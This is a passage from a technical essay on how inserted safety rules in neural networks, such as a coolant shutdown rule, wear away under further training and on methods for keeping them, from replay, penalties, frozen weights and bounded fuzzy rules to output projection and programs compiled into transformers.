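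- Another inserted rule required six particular letters, CTTGAC, in fixed positions. The closest extracted rule is satisfied by any three of five of those letters.
- One extracted rule has a veto that no inserted rule had. A C or a G in one position prevents the rule from ever applying.

All of these changes are reasonable for finding genes. For a shutdown rule, the second change would cause more shutdowns and the third could prevent a necessary one. A single round of training can therefore remove some rules, preserve others and add a dangerous exception, so an average over all the rules would give very little information about any one of them.

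The network probably lost the twist rules because the examples gave them little support, not because its weights drifted. EITHER, a program that edits rules directly and has no weights to drift, dropped them too. LINUS, which could use the biologists' conclusions as extra inputs, rarely used the one about the twist. Engineers could make the same comparison for a hazard rule. If the rule disappears from the network but a rule-editing program given the same data keeps it, drift is a likely cause.

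### Wrong rules and rules that never apply

Towell and Shavlik also damaged the promoter rules before inserting them, to see how much error the method could tolerate. They added unnecessary conditions, deleted necessary ones, inverted conditions, removed whole rules and added random ones. Unnecessary conditions did little harm. Even with one added for every two original conditions, the trained network beat one that started without rules. Inverted conditions did the most damage. Inverting 30% of the conditions made the trained network worse than one that started without rules, as did deleting more than about 10% of the rules.

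The random rules had almost no effect on accuracy. Towell and Shavlik explain that such a rule has four conditions on average, each with a one in four chance of being true, so it matches about one sequence in 256. There were only 106 sequences, so most of these rules probably matched none of them.

The random rules are the closest thing in the Wisconsin experiments to a hazard rule, because a coolant rule also applies to almost nothing in the data. The network's accuracy would have been the same whether training had kept, weakened or erased the random rules, and Towell and Shavlik had no reason to find out which. Their tests show that a rarely used rule doesn't hurt a network, but not that the rule will still work when it is needed.

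Towell and Shavlik also tested networks on artificial puzzles with 432 possible cases and known solutions. They inserted a corrupted version of the solution into a network, then trained it on more and more cases until it got all 432 right. On the simpler puzzle, the network recovered from all five kinds of corruption. For four of them, MofN extracted exactly the correct rules, so the examples had completely replaced the inserted mistakes.

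In the harder puzzle, a case belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Seven of 15 corruptions, including inserting "exactly four" instead of "exactly two", left the network unable to learn even its training examples. These networks got stuck in a local minimum, a set of weights from which every small change makes the error larger. Towell and Shavlik had hoped they would do as well as a network with random starting weights, which could learn the puzzle from about 47% of the cases.

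Further training can therefore easily erase an inserted rule, but it can also have difficulty removing one. An engineer can't tell whether the data support or contradict a rule just by checking whether it survived.

### Stronger rules

In recurrent networks, rule strength acts much like w in KBANN, and a very strong rule is hard to correct through training. According to Elsarrar's summary of Giles and Omlin, a wrong rule also becomes harder to detect as its strength rises, because the extracted rules become harder to compare with the original knowledge.

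The coolant unit suggests that, in the simplest case, strengthening a rule makes it only modestly harder to correct. Suppose the rule is wrong, and engineers train the unit on examples in which a hot vessel without coolant should keep running. About 14 of these examples overturn the rule when w = 4, and about 25 when w = 8. Doubling the strength therefore makes the rule less than twice as hard to correct but about 150 times as durable against ordinary readings, which seems a very good trade-off for a hazard rule.

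This result depends on using cross-entropy and on the unit being the network's output. With squared error, the same correction takes about 77 examples for w = 4 and 345 for w = 8. Hidden units are also slow to correct, whichever error measure is used, because the error a hidden unit receives shrinks as its activation approaches 0 or 1. Most inserted rules sit in hidden units, which may be why strong rules resisted correction in larger networks.

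Making a rule stronger also only delays the drift. The 73,000 steps for w = 8 are less than a tenth of one pass through the plant log.

### Elsarrar's two tests

In Elsarrar's network, each inserted rule is a neuron at a point in the input space, so there are no rule weights for further training to weaken. Training moves the nearest neuron toward each example and moves its neighbors by a smaller amount. A neuron that represents a hazard rule can therefore move even if no example is near it.

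The temperature controller's "keep heating" neuron starts at 100 °C and its shutdown neuron at 290 °C, so it switches at 195 °C. If every training example is an ordinary reading of 150 °C and moves the neighboring shutdown neuron 1% of the way toward that temperature, then after 100 examples the shutdown neuron is at about 201 °C and the switch has moved down to about 176 °C. After 500 examples, the shutdown neuron is within one degree of 150 °C. The first failures are false alarms, the opposite of what happens in the coolant unit. But if training then changes the shutdown neuron's stored output to "keep heating" to fit the ordinary readings now nearest to it, the shutdown rule is lost.

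Elsarrar first tested insertion on the Iris flower measurements, with a network that could grow to at most four neurons. Ten training runs started from two random neurons, and ten started from neurons placed by inserted rules. Each run used a random three quarters of the 150 flowers for training and the rest for testing.

| | Without inserted rules | With inserted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 92.4% | 94.7% |
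| Accuracy of the extracted rules | 90.2% | 94.2% |

The thesis reports improvements of 2.5% for the network and 2.2% for the extracted rules, while the differences in the table are 2.3 and 4.0 percentage points. The 2.5% is correct as a relative gain (from 92.4 to 94.7), but the 2.2% matches neither the relative nor the absolute gain for the rules. It equals the gap between the network and its rules before insertion, so it may be a mistake.

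Each test set held 37 or 38 flowers, so the network's gain is less than one flower per test. Averaging over ten runs makes that gain more meaningful, but the source of the rules is a bigger problem. No botanist was available, and Elsarrar inserted a "typical" set resembling rules already extracted from such networks. Those rules came from data, quite possibly including flowers that later appeared in the tests. The experiment shows that a network does slightly better if it starts near a solution that training has found before. It is weak evidence about the effect of adding knowledge that the data lack, which is the purpose of a hazard rule.

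The second test did use an expert, the researcher on county mortality whose rules and midpoints appeared earlier. She chose twelve measures in three groups: social conditions, socioeconomic status, and access to things like transport and the internet. The data covered 3,058 US counties, again with a quarter held back for testing. The accuracies are averages over repeated training (the thesis mentions both five and ten runs):

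| Measures used | Network without rules | Network with rules | Extracted rules without | Extracted rules with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 65.2% | 71.2% | 67.4% | 71.6% |
| Socioeconomic and social | 67.2% | 71.0% | 67.8% | 71.8% |
| Socioeconomic and access | 63.6% | 70.8% | 64.0% | 71.0% |
| Social and access | 78.6% | 79.8% | 49.2% | 56.4% |
| Socioeconomic only | 67.4% | 69.4% | 67.4% | 69.6% |
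| Social only | 67.2% | 67.8% | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Access only | 73.0% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 61.8% |

Insertion raised the network's accuracy in six of the seven comparisons, by up to 7.2 points. This result is better than the one for flowers because the knowledge came from a person. However, the comparison network started from two random points, so some of the gain could come from starting with more neurons in sensible places rather than from the content of the rules. A third network, starting with the same number of neurons placed on randomly chosen counties, would have helped to separate these two effects.

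Neither test measured whether the inserted rules survived training. Elsarrar writes that training produced rules similar to the inserted ones, but gives no figure for the similarity, and the sample rules printed for the county data come from preliminary runs without insertion. Agreement between the extracted rules and the network was close to 100% in most of these comparisons, but this doesn't show that the inserted rules survived, because agreement would be just as high for a network that had discarded everything the expert contributed.

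Retention would have been easy to measure. Each of the expert's rules describes a box of counties, so one could invent a thousand counties inside each box and count how many the network classifies as the rule requires, once before training and once after. The count before training is necessary because midpoint insertion can produce a network that violates a rule from the start.

### Refinement and retention are different goals

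Towell and Shavlik, like Elsarrar, count it as a success when training changes the inserted rules. They judge a network by its accuracy on examples like those in the training data, and by that standard a network that corrects its rules is better than one that keeps them.

A hazard rule needs a different standard, because the training data usually contain no evidence about whether it is right. The biologists' rules failed on all 53 real promoters, which was good reason to change them, whereas training weakens the coolant rule using readings to which it doesn't apply. Before accepting a changed hazard rule as a refinement, engineers can count the training examples that meet the rule's conditions. If there are none, the change can't be a correction, and they should restore the rule. If there are some and their labels contradict the rule, a person has to review them.

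Even labels that contradict a rule may not justify changing it. Suppose a plant's log contains twenty readings with a hot vessel and no coolant, and in fifteen of them the plant kept running because an operator restarted the pump by hand within seconds. Training on these labels teaches the network that a hot vessel without coolant usually needs no shutdown, because the labels accurately record the outcome but leave out the operator's intervention.

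Engineers can still accept some changes to a hazard rule. Data might show, for example, that a temperature threshold is too high. Lowering it would be safe because the new rule would still cover every hazardous case that the old one covered.

A direct experiment on retention would leave all hazardous examples out of the training data. Otherwise, a network could lose the inserted rule and relearn it from those examples, just as a second network with no inserted rule would learn it. Without the examples, any compliance beyond the second network's must come from the insertion. The experimenters would test both networks on many hazardous inputs at regular intervals during training. They should record outputs as well as decisions, because an output can weaken before the decision changes. After 400 steps, for example, the coolant unit still passes every test of the rule, but its output has dropped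 from 0.88 to 0.53, and it fails about 80 steps later.

None of the experiments described here measured how well an inserted rule survives training, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so either. The closest is a comparison by eye of the inserted and extracted rules in one promoter network. The networks in the published tests were small, with about 3,000 links in the promoter network and a handful of neurons in Elsarrar's. The drift calculation gives some reason to expect rules to wear away faster in larger networks, because every extra input that is on in both ordinary and hazardous cases speeds up the drift. But a larger network might represent the two cases with mostly separate units, which would slow the drift, and only measurement could settle which effect is stronger.

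## Can learning be restricted so that a hazard rule cannot be lost?

The network gradually lost the coolant rule because nothing in its training preserved it. Engineers can add weak safeguards, which make this less likely. Strong safeguards make it impossible for the network to violate the rule, whatever it learns, but they also limit what else it can learn.

### Replaying emergencies

The simplest remedy is to keep mixing examples of the hazard into later training, which researchers call replay. Replay usually requires a store of old examples, but engineers can generate examples for an inserted rule because the rule gives both the conditions and the correct output.

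Suppose engineers train the two-input coolant unit from the drift calculation with one made-up emergency after every 50 ordinary readings. Its output for an emergency falls from 0.88 to about 0.6 over roughly the first 700 readings, then slowly recovers. The unit therefore never stops triggering the shutdown, whereas without replay it stopped after about 480 readings.

The same schedule fails for the unit with 17 extra sensors because that unit loses the rule in fewer than 30 readings, before the first replayed emergency arrives. Later replays would start to repair the damage, but a plant that runs while its controller learns would be unprotected in the meantime. The right amount of replay depends on the network around the rule, so engineers have to find it by testing.

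Replay also protects the rule only in the kinds of situations its examples cover. If pressure is rising in every made-up emergency, the network can still learn a dangerous exception for when pressure is steady. Engineers should therefore vary all the other sensors' readings, including combinations that look implausible, since a broken sensor can produce them.

### Protecting and restoring weights

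Engineers can also penalize changes to the weights themselves, by adding this term to the training error:

penalty = (c / 2) × sum of (current weight − inserted weight)²

The sum includes the biases, and c sets how strongly the penalty pulls each weight and bias back to its inserted value. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known method of this type, also multiplies each term by how much the old behavior depends on that weight, as estimated from examples of that behavior. Estimates from a plant log with almost no emergencies would mostly reflect which weights matter in ordinary operation, so engineers would again need made-up emergencies.

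With c = 0.1, training on ordinary readings pushes the coolant unit's weights away from their inserted values until the penalty balances the push. The two-input unit's output for an emergency settles at 0.77, so it keeps the rule. The unit with 17 extra sensors settles at 0.43 and loses the rule because 19 small weight changes add up, though each is at most about 0.12 and incurs little penalty.

Periodic re-insertion resets the rule's weights to their original values at regular intervals. Resetting the two-input unit every 400 steps would work, since its output for an emergency is still 0.53 by then. But in the unit with extra sensors, most of the damage is in the links that started at zero. Resetting only the original two weights and the bias just after that unit loses the rule brings its output back to 0.55, but it loses the rule again about six steps later. Resetting the links that started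 at zero as well would restore the rule fully, but it would also erase anything useful the unit had learned from the extra sensors.

### Penalizing violations

The remedies so far penalize wrong answers on chosen examples or changes to chosen weights. A more direct approach is to penalize breaking the rule. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *Training Neural Networks with Classification Rules for Incorporating Domain Knowledge*, give a general formula for if-then rules. The penalty is zero when a rule's conditions are false, and otherwise it grows with the distance between the network's output and the required one. For the coolant rule, their version becomes:

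rule penalty = −ln(shutdown output) if the temperature is high and coolant is not flowing, otherwise 0

total error = ordinary error + λ × average rule penalty

The number λ sets how much the rule matters compared with fitting the data. In an emergency, the penalty is 0.13 for an output of 0.88, 0.69 for an output of 0.5, and 4.6 for an output of 0.01.

Training minimizes an average penalty, and a low average doesn't rule out a violation. Suppose engineers test two networks on 1,000 emergencies. Network A outputs 0.999 in 999 of them and 0.01 in the last one, where it fails to shut the plant down. Network B outputs 0.99 every time and never fails. Network A still has the lower average penalty, 0.0056 compared with 0.0101 for Network B.

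The average is even less informative if engineers take it over the whole plant log. A network that outputs 0.01 in all twenty emergencies has an average penalty of only 0.00009 over a million readings. With λ = 1, reducing the average error on ordinary readings by 0.0001 would outweigh that penalty. Averaging over the emergencies alone has the same effect as multiplying λ by 50,000, a far larger change than most adjustments to λ.

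If the training data contain no emergencies, the penalty is always zero and has no effect. Engineers can fix this by adding made-up emergency inputs, which don't need labels because the rule supplies the required output.

Zhang and colleagues tested their penalty on real data from 19 aircraft, where the task was to detect faults in the systems that slow a plane after landing. They used an expert rule that a fault is more likely if the subsystems are too far out of step with each other. The training data held only 11 examples of the hard-to-detect type of fault, and the test data held 20. Averaged over ten runs, the network found 46.5% of those faults without the rule and 49.0% with it, or 9.3 and 9.8 faults out of 20. These detection rates don't show how often the network obeyed the rule, and a rule about what is "more likely" is hard to violate clearly.

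For several rules at once, Zhang and colleagues train a second network to score how much each rule should count. The scores add up to 1, and engineers can supply a starting guess. This helps when some of an expert's rules may be useless. It would be dangerous for hazard rules, because a rule could receive a score near 0 and lose its penalty, and raising the coolant rule's score would lower the pressure rule's score.

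### Trusted Neural Networks

*Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control* (Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues, 2018) applied penalties to driving. The paper defines a Trusted Neural Network as one that satisfies safety constraints critical to its application, and its experiments show how far training with a penalty falls short of meeting that definition.

The clearest experiment is a toy problem in which a car moves along a two-lane road with an obstacle in the left lane. At each of ten positions, the car can go straight, turn left or turn right. Ghosh and colleagues wanted to teach a rule that forbids turning left from the left lane or right from the right lane, since either would take the car into the curb. They generated training data in which the car took the best action 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time, so the data contained many violations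 of the rule.

Without the rule, the small network learned from the bad examples in the data and gave a left turn from the starting position a probability of about 0.1. Adding a penalty with λ = 1 reduced this to 0.0093, which shows that a rule can override bad examples. But a car that chose its actions according to the reduced probabilities would still have a 61% chance of making at least one forbidden left turn in 100 such decisions. A car that always took the most likely action should turn right from that position with or without the penalty.

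Ghosh and colleagues note that a higher λ would reduce the probability further. But the probability could never reach zero, because the network's final step, a softmax, gives every action a probability above zero. The rule requires exactly zero, so no finite weights in this network can satisfy it.

The other experiments used TORCS, a car-racing simulator. Ghosh and colleagues recorded a simple automatic driver on ten tracks with no other cars, then trained networks to predict its steering. They made one data set from a fixed driving pattern and a harder one with some randomness. Two rules required the car to steer back towards the middle of the road when it was near an edge.

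In the main design, a "data head" learned to steer from camera images and sensor readings, while a "logic head" learned to satisfy the rules. The two shared some layers, and the logic head also received the data head's output. The rules therefore influenced the data head only indirectly.

Ghosh and colleagues measured safety with a danger score, which adds up how far the predicted steering points the wrong way whenever the car is near an edge. On the simpler data, increasing λ reduced both the data head's prediction error and its danger score. When λ was too high, training got worse, especially for the logic head, and on the harder data a high λ also raised the logic head's danger score. Ghosh and colleagues suggest a very high λ for rules that engineers want strictly enforced, but their own results show that this can make the logic head's steering less safe.

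A sum is also a poor measure for a hazard, because one violation of 0.5 scores the same as fifty violations of 0.01. The networks predicted steering for recorded drives, so these scores don't show what would happen if a network's mistake took the car somewhere the recorded driver never went.

In a second design, each training step has two parts. The first moves the weights to fit the data better, and the second looks for nearby weights that violate the rules less:

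new weights = the w that minimizes ½ × (distance from the data step's weights)² + step size × λ × violation(w)

On the TORCS data, this method trained faster and reached a lower prediction error than training without the rules. It still balances reducing the violation against the distance, so it can stop before the violation reaches zero.

Penalties remain a standard method. *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, an April 2026 tutorial by Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, lists them first among the ways to combine rules with networks and gives essentially the same formula. One variant it describes, semantic loss, penalizes a network more when it gives less total probability to outputs that satisfy a logical formula. Another trains a "teacher" that enforces the rules, then trains a "student" network to imitate it. The student may imitate the teacher imperfectly, so this method has the same weakness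 as a penalty. Oneto and colleagues also note that the methods are hard to compare because some improve accuracy and others mainly improve obedience to the rules, and they call for benchmarks that measure both.

### Why freezing one unit isn't enough

Engineers can freeze a rule's weights so that training cannot change them. In a KBANN network, the coolant rule has its own hidden unit, which connects to the shutdown unit with a weight of 4. The shutdown unit has a bias of 2. Engineers could freeze the hidden unit's weights and bias but let the shutdown unit keep learning.

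The hidden unit's activation is 0.88 in an emergency and 0.12 in ordinary operation, and it stays that way. Ordinary readings labeled "keep running" now change only the shutdown unit. Each one raises its bias and slightly lowers its weight from the hidden unit:

| | At insertion | After about 150 ordinary readings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit's activation in an emergency | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Weight to the shutdown unit | 4 | 3.84 |
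| Shutdown unit's bias | 2 | 3.38 |
| Shutdown output in an emergency | 0.82 | 0.50 |

The frozen unit still detects every emergency, but the shutdown unit no longer responds to it, so an engineer who inspected only the frozen unit would wrongly conclude that the rule was safe. The network loses the rule about three times as fast as the single unit did with no protection, partly because its outputs start closer to the threshold and partly because the learning has to happen in the few numbers that can still change.

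Freezing the shutdown unit's bias and its weight from the coolant unit helps protect the rule, but other links can still override it. In an emergency, the frozen parts put the shutdown unit's net input 1.52 above its bias. If another hidden unit is fully on and connects to the shutdown unit with a weight of −2, the net input falls to 0.48 below the bias and the output falls to 0.38.

Engineers can prevent this by forbidding negative weights on all other links into the shutdown unit. Activations can't be negative, so the rest of the network can only add to the unit's total. If engineers also remove or freeze any links from other sensors into the coolant unit, the output in an emergency can never fall below 0.82, whatever the network learns.

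The drawback of this restriction is that the network can learn new reasons to shut down but can never learn to cancel a false alarm from the coolant rule. If the temperature threshold is ten degrees too low, an engineer has to correct it by hand. This may well be acceptable for a chemical plant, but not for an aircraft engine, where a needless shutdown is itself a hazard.

### Bounding the weights

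A less rigid option is to let the rule's weights change within limits. For the two-input coolant unit, the total in an emergency is the temperature weight minus the bias, and this total starts at 2. If neither the weight nor the bias may move by more than d, the total can't fall below 2 − 2 × d, so any limit smaller than 1 keeps the total positive and guarantees that the rule holds.

Each additional sensor that might be on during an emergency reduces how far each number may move. With 17 extra sensors, changes in nineteen numbers can weaken the rule, so each must move by less than 2/19, or about 0.105. With 1,000 extra sensors, the limit is about 0.002, which leaves very little room to learn. The limits are tight because they allow for the worst case, in which every number moves in the harmful direction at once.

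It is better to limit the weights in combination. After each training step, a program can check whether the emergency total has fallen below 1 and, if so, move the weights to the nearest values that bring it back to 1. For the two-input unit, this means raising the temperature weight and lowering the bias by equal amounts. The coolant weight remains free, so training can still make it more negative, which makes the unit more confident about ordinary readings. Because the emergency total stays at 1 or more, the unit's output for an emergency never falls below 0.73.

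The correction slows learning because it undoes two thirds of each step's effect on ordinary readings. The unit needs about 1,260 steps to reach an ordinary output of 0.007, compared with 480 without the limit, but the hazard rule stays intact. With extra sensors, the program would also have to include their negative weights when calculating the worst emergency total.

In a network with several layers, the effect of one weight depends on the others, and the set of safe weights can have a complicated shape. Checking after every training step that the weights are still in that set can then become as hard as verifying the whole network. The York researchers chose a different kind of network, in which engineers can work out the effects of limiting individual numbers.

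### The York fuzzy network

*Using fuzzy self-organising maps for safety critical systems* (Kurd and Kelly, 2007) presents the Safety Critical Artificial Neural Network (SCANN), a constrained version of an existing fuzzy self-organizing map. In a self-organizing map, each neuron represents a region of possible inputs, and training moves the neurons to fit the data. In the fuzzy version, each neuron corresponds to a readable rule that can apply to a degree between 0 and 1. Engineers derive limits on these rules from hazard analysis, and learning must stay within those limits.

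A heater controller with two rules shows how such limits can support a proof (the numbers are invented):

- If the temperature is near 100 °C, set the heater to 60%. This rule applies fully at 100 °C and fades to nothing at 20 and 180 °C.
- If the temperature is high, set the heater to 0%. This rule starts to apply above 100 °C and applies fully from 180 °C upwards.

The controller averages the rules' outputs, weighting each by the degree to which its rule applies. At 140 °C, both weights are 0.5, so the heater runs at 30%. At 170 °C, the weights are 0.125 and 0.875, so the heater runs at 7.5%.

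Suppose hazard analysis shows that the heater must never exceed 5% at 180 °C or above. Engineers could let learning change the second rule's output, but only between 0 and 5%. Only the second rule applies at these temperatures, and an average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so the heater stays at or below 5% whatever values within that range are learned. Engineers don't have to test individual temperatures or search through combinations of units to confirm this.

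The argument fails if learning can also widen the temperature range of the first rule. If that rule fades out at 200 °C instead of 180 °C, it still applies to degree 0.1 at 190 °C. The heater then runs at 5.5%, even if the second rule's output is still 0%. Learning could also narrow the ranges until no rule applies between 150 and 160 °C, leaving the controller with no output there. So engineers need to limit where each rule applies as well as its output.

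Kurd and colleagues describe SCANN's limits as "functional safety barriers", which allow an action only when certain preconditions hold. They state that the barriers guarantee behavior within the derived bounds and prevent the failure modes that engineers have identified, such as a missing output, an unwanted output or a sudden jump in the output. The network can tune its existing rules and generate new ones while the barriers stay in place. Kurd and Kelly therefore base their argument for SCANN's safety on how it is built, rather than only on how well it performs in tests.

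The test case was a jet engine. Air enters through adjustable guide vanes, passes through compressors, and burns with fuel before leaving through a nozzle of variable size. An adaptive controller can set the vanes, the fuel flow or the nozzle. The main hazard is surge, an airflow instability that can destroy the engine. Engineers control it by keeping the engine below a "working line", which lies a safe distance from the conditions where surge begins.

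Kurd and Kelly tested SCANN with a simulation tool and a computer model of the engine. They report that it could adapt to changes such as engine wear and was more cost-efficient than conventional approaches, and they also present these results as evidence of its safety. Adapting to wear is a sensible test, because a fixed controller suits an engine less well as it wears. But the simulation is weaker evidence than the argument about the rules for the claim that the controller can't leave its bounds, because it covers only the conditions they simulated.

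The group later called bounds impractical to derive for a controller with several inputs, probably largely because of the number of rules. Engineers need five rules for a single temperature input with five ranges, but up to 625 for four inputs with five ranges each, and each rule needs its own bounds.

The group also acknowledged that engineers can't analyze each controller separately. Suppose an engine has a surge margin of 11% and needs at least 6.6%. The fuel controller and the nozzle controller can each reduce the margin by 3 points within their bounds. The engine is safe if only one does so, but if both do so at once, the margin falls to 5%, although neither controller has broken a rule.

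The bounds may also stop being appropriate, as when a pilot needs maximum thrust to avoid a collision. Kurd and colleagues propose recalculating the bounds in flight. A program would search for new controller settings, predict their effects with a detailed engine model, and reject any settings that are too risky. They warn that switching to new bounds could cause a sudden jump in the output, so the system would also need functions that smooth the transition.

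This would make the controller more flexible, but the guarantee would then depend on the engine model staying accurate as the engine wears out or fails. Kurd and colleagues note that a change of one degree in the outside temperature can change internal temperatures by several tens of degrees. The proposal also gives up some of the advantage of fixed bounds, which engineers could check before takeoff. Kurd and colleagues present it as a framework that still needs much work.

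### Building the rule into the output

Engineers can leave all the network's weights free and constrain only the final answer. They add an output layer that has no trainable weights and replaces every forbidden output with a permitted one. For the coolant rule, with true-or-false inputs, the layer can be very simple:

final shutdown output = the larger of the network's shutdown output and the hazard signal

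The hazard signal is 1 if the temperature is high and coolant is not flowing, and 0 otherwise. When the signal is 1, the final output is also 1, even if the network's own output is 0.01.

Rules about several continuous outputs require a projection, which finds the nearest permitted output. Suppose the heater's power must not exceed the coolant pump's power while the vessel is hot, with both measured as percentages. The layer calculates:

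excess = heater − pump, or 0 if this is negative

final heater = heater − excess / 2

final pump = pump + excess / 2

If the network's initial output is 80% for the heater and 40% for the pump, the excess is 40 percentage points, and the layer changes both to 60%. If the initial output is 30% and 50%, the layer changes nothing. The one-line proof is that whenever there is an excess, the two corrections together remove exactly that excess. This is true for every set of weights, so it remains true after any further training.

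Enforcing several rules at once is harder. If a second rule limits the pump to 50%, reducing it from 60% to 50% leaves the heater at 60% and breaks the first rule again. The nearest output that satisfies both rules is 50% for each. With many rules, the layer has to solve a small optimization problem for every output, which takes time. If it stops early, the output may still slightly violate a rule. Oneto and colleagues note that enforcing rules while a network is in use can make its outputs more consistent, but that reasoning with complex constraints can take a lot of computation, and that approximations that make training easier can make the reasoning logically unsound.

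Some sets of permitted outputs also cause sudden jumps. If a valve must be either fully open or fully closed, a proposal to open it 49% of the way becomes closed, and 51% becomes open. Small fluctuations in a sensor reading could make the valve switch back and forth. If two rules conflict, there may be no permitted output.

An output layer also doesn't make the network retain the rule. With the simple shutdown layer, the final output in an emergency is 1 whatever the network proposes, so the training error is zero and training doesn't correct the proposal. The network can lose the rule completely without anyone noticing. This doesn't matter while the layer works, but if engineers later reuse the network without it, the controller may fail to shut down a hot vessel that has no coolant. They should therefore test the network's own outputs as well as the final ones.

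A layer like this is close to an external monitor, except that engineers can train the network with the layer in place, so the network learns to work within the limits. If a broken flow meter shows normal flow, the layer does nothing, just like a monitor that uses the same sensors.

Even with perfect sensors, the layer guarantees only that each output is permitted. A rule that switches the heater off at 180 °C allows full heating at 179 °C, and stored heat may then carry the vessel to 185 °C. To prevent this, the rule must account for what the plant will do next, which requires a model of the plant. The guarantee then also depends on that model.

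### Comparing the guarantees

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing for any particular input; failures on replayed emergencies raise the training error | The examples resemble real emergencies and appear often enough | Extra training |
| Penalty on weight changes | Nothing about the rule itself; large changes become less likely | The penalty is strong enough and covers every link that can affect the rule | Slower learning |
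| Periodic re-insertion | The rule holds immediately after each reset | The reset covers every weight that can affect the rule | Loss of useful learning |
| Penalty on violations | Nothing for any particular input; violations become rarer or smaller | Training includes hazardous inputs and a suitable λ | Possible loss of accuracy |
| Frozen path with no negative weights on other links | The rule holds whatever the rest of the network learns | The rule and its inputs are correct | The network can't learn to cancel false alarms |
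| Bounded weights | The rule holds for all weights within the bounds | The bounds allow for the worst combination | Little room to learn when there are many inputs |
| Bounded fuzzy rules (SCANN) | The output stays within limits from hazard analysis during learning | The limits suit current conditions and account for other controllers | Bounds are impractical to derive for several inputs |
| Output projection | Every output is permitted, whatever the weights are | The rules are correct and consistent, the inputs are correct, and the projection is exact | Computing time; the network underneath may lose the rule |

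## What corresponds to rule insertion in large present-day networks?

Every version of the coolant rule so far has relied on an input or a hidden unit that stands for "coolant is flowing". A large language model has no such unit. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. If the text includes "flow in the jacket has dropped to nothing", the model represents the loss of coolant flow as a pattern across many of those numbers. A network that processes camera images has the same problem, because no single pixel stands for "coolant is flowing".

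Suppose engineers found the pattern for "coolant is flowing" and attached KBANN's weights to it. The pattern would probably overlap with others. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) discusses superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share them. If the coolant pattern overlaps by 0.6 with the pattern for "the shift report is complete", a completed report produces a coolant reading of 0.6 even when no coolant is flowing. In an emergency, the coolant unit's total is then 4 − 2.4 − 2 = −0.4, so its output is 0.40 and the plant keeps running, even though the rule's weights are correct.

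Engineers can avoid this by separating recognition from reasoning. Oneto and colleagues describe DeepProbLog, in which a neural network recognizes inputs such as handwritten digits and a logic program reasons about the results. The rule stays readable, but its inputs are still the network's predictions, which may be wrong. Because the rule also stays outside the network's weights, this design is more like a monitor than rule insertion.

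The closest counterpart to rule insertion is compiling a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Adding safety material to the training text is a much looser counterpart.

### Compiling a program with Tracr

In a transformer, each token position has its own list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately.

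Tracr is a compiler from Google DeepMind for programs written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to these two kinds of layer. Suppose a plant sends status messages in a fixed vocabulary that includes "hot" and "dry", where "dry" means that no coolant is flowing. The coolant rule could then be this program:

1. At each position, write 1 if the word is "hot" and 0 otherwise. Do the same for "dry".
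2. At each position, average these values over all the words so far.
3. Output "shut down" if both averages are above 0.

For the message "hot, steady, dry", both averages are one third at the last word, so the output there is "shut down". MLP layers would carry out the first and last instructions, and an attention layer would compute the averages.

Tracr compiles a program in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph of operations.
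2. List every value that each operation could produce.
3. Translate each operation into an attention block or an MLP block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers.
5. Give each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, and stack the blocks into a model.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

Each variable has its own dimensions, so nothing overlaps as it did in the shift report example. The list of possible values is finite only because the vocabulary and message length are fixed.

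One of Lindner and colleagues' examples computes the fraction of words so far that are "x". The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream and four layers, two of which do nothing. They also compiled programs that sort numbers and check whether brackets balance. They had to leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step that standard language models use. They expected nobody would ever compile a full language model this way.

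Compilation encodes the rule exactly in a transformer, as KBANN does in simpler networks. But the plant program would react only to the word "dry", not to "the pump has stopped".

### Compiled circuits inside language models

By 2026, researchers were compiling programs into already trained language models. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Sah (2026) adds arithmetic and logic circuits to two such models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, which have roughly three and four billion parameters. The method uses no training examples. It widens the residual stream and puts the circuit in the new dimensions, because clearing space among the existing ones would destroy information the model uses. For logic circuits in Granite, it adds 296 dimensions to the original 2,560.

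Layer normalization is a serious obstacle because it multiplies all the numbers at a position by a factor that the compiler can't know in advance. Sah reports that this factor varies more than 250-fold, so a compiled "1" might reach the next layer as 0.1 or as 20. To correct for this, the circuit carries a reference value alongside each stored value and computes with their ratio, which stays the same because normalization multiplies both by the same factor.

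The logic circuits combine three conditions, any of which may be negated, and gave the right answer in all 1,728 test cases. The coolant rule has only two conditions, so its logic is within this range. On 1,200 arithmetic problems with up to six digits, the compiled Qwen model made no mistakes and Granite got about ten wrong. For comparison, Sah trained the same two models on 12,800 worked examples using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The trained models reached only 42.2% and 61.7% accuracy, though longer training might have helped.

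Granite's mistakes disappeared when the circuit used 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Sah's proof that rounding errors stay small enough covers the 32-bit version, but its worst-case bound is too loose to cover larger intermediate values in the 16-bit format. An engineer with a proof for a compiled rule therefore has to check which number format the proof assumes, particularly if somebody later compresses the model to save memory.

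In *LM²*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) compiled something much larger, a small language model that writes children's stories one character at a time, into 40 new layers in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The compiled story model has 5.7 million nonzero weights and, in the tested runs, produced the same characters as a separate copy. The combined model occupies 18.1 GB, while Qwen's 0.8 billion parameters alone would need only about 1.6 GB at 16 bits each. The story model's weights came from training, so this is evidence about how large a computation people can compile, not about rules that a person wrote.

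Chawla and Dhiman also describe Qwenputer, a 32-bit processor compiled into Qwen3.5-4B. It can in principle run ordinary programs, but an extended version, QwenPU, needs about 25,000 tokens of internal work for each character of a story, compared with one token in LM². A two-condition rule would take far fewer steps than a story, but engineers would still have to count those steps, because a late shutdown is also a hazard.

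In LM², the compiled part runs only when called. A routing program prompts the host model to judge whether a message requests a story, then compares the model's scores for "yes" and "no". A hazard rule installed this way would be exact, but whether it ran would depend on the host model's learned judgment.

### What further training does to a compiled program

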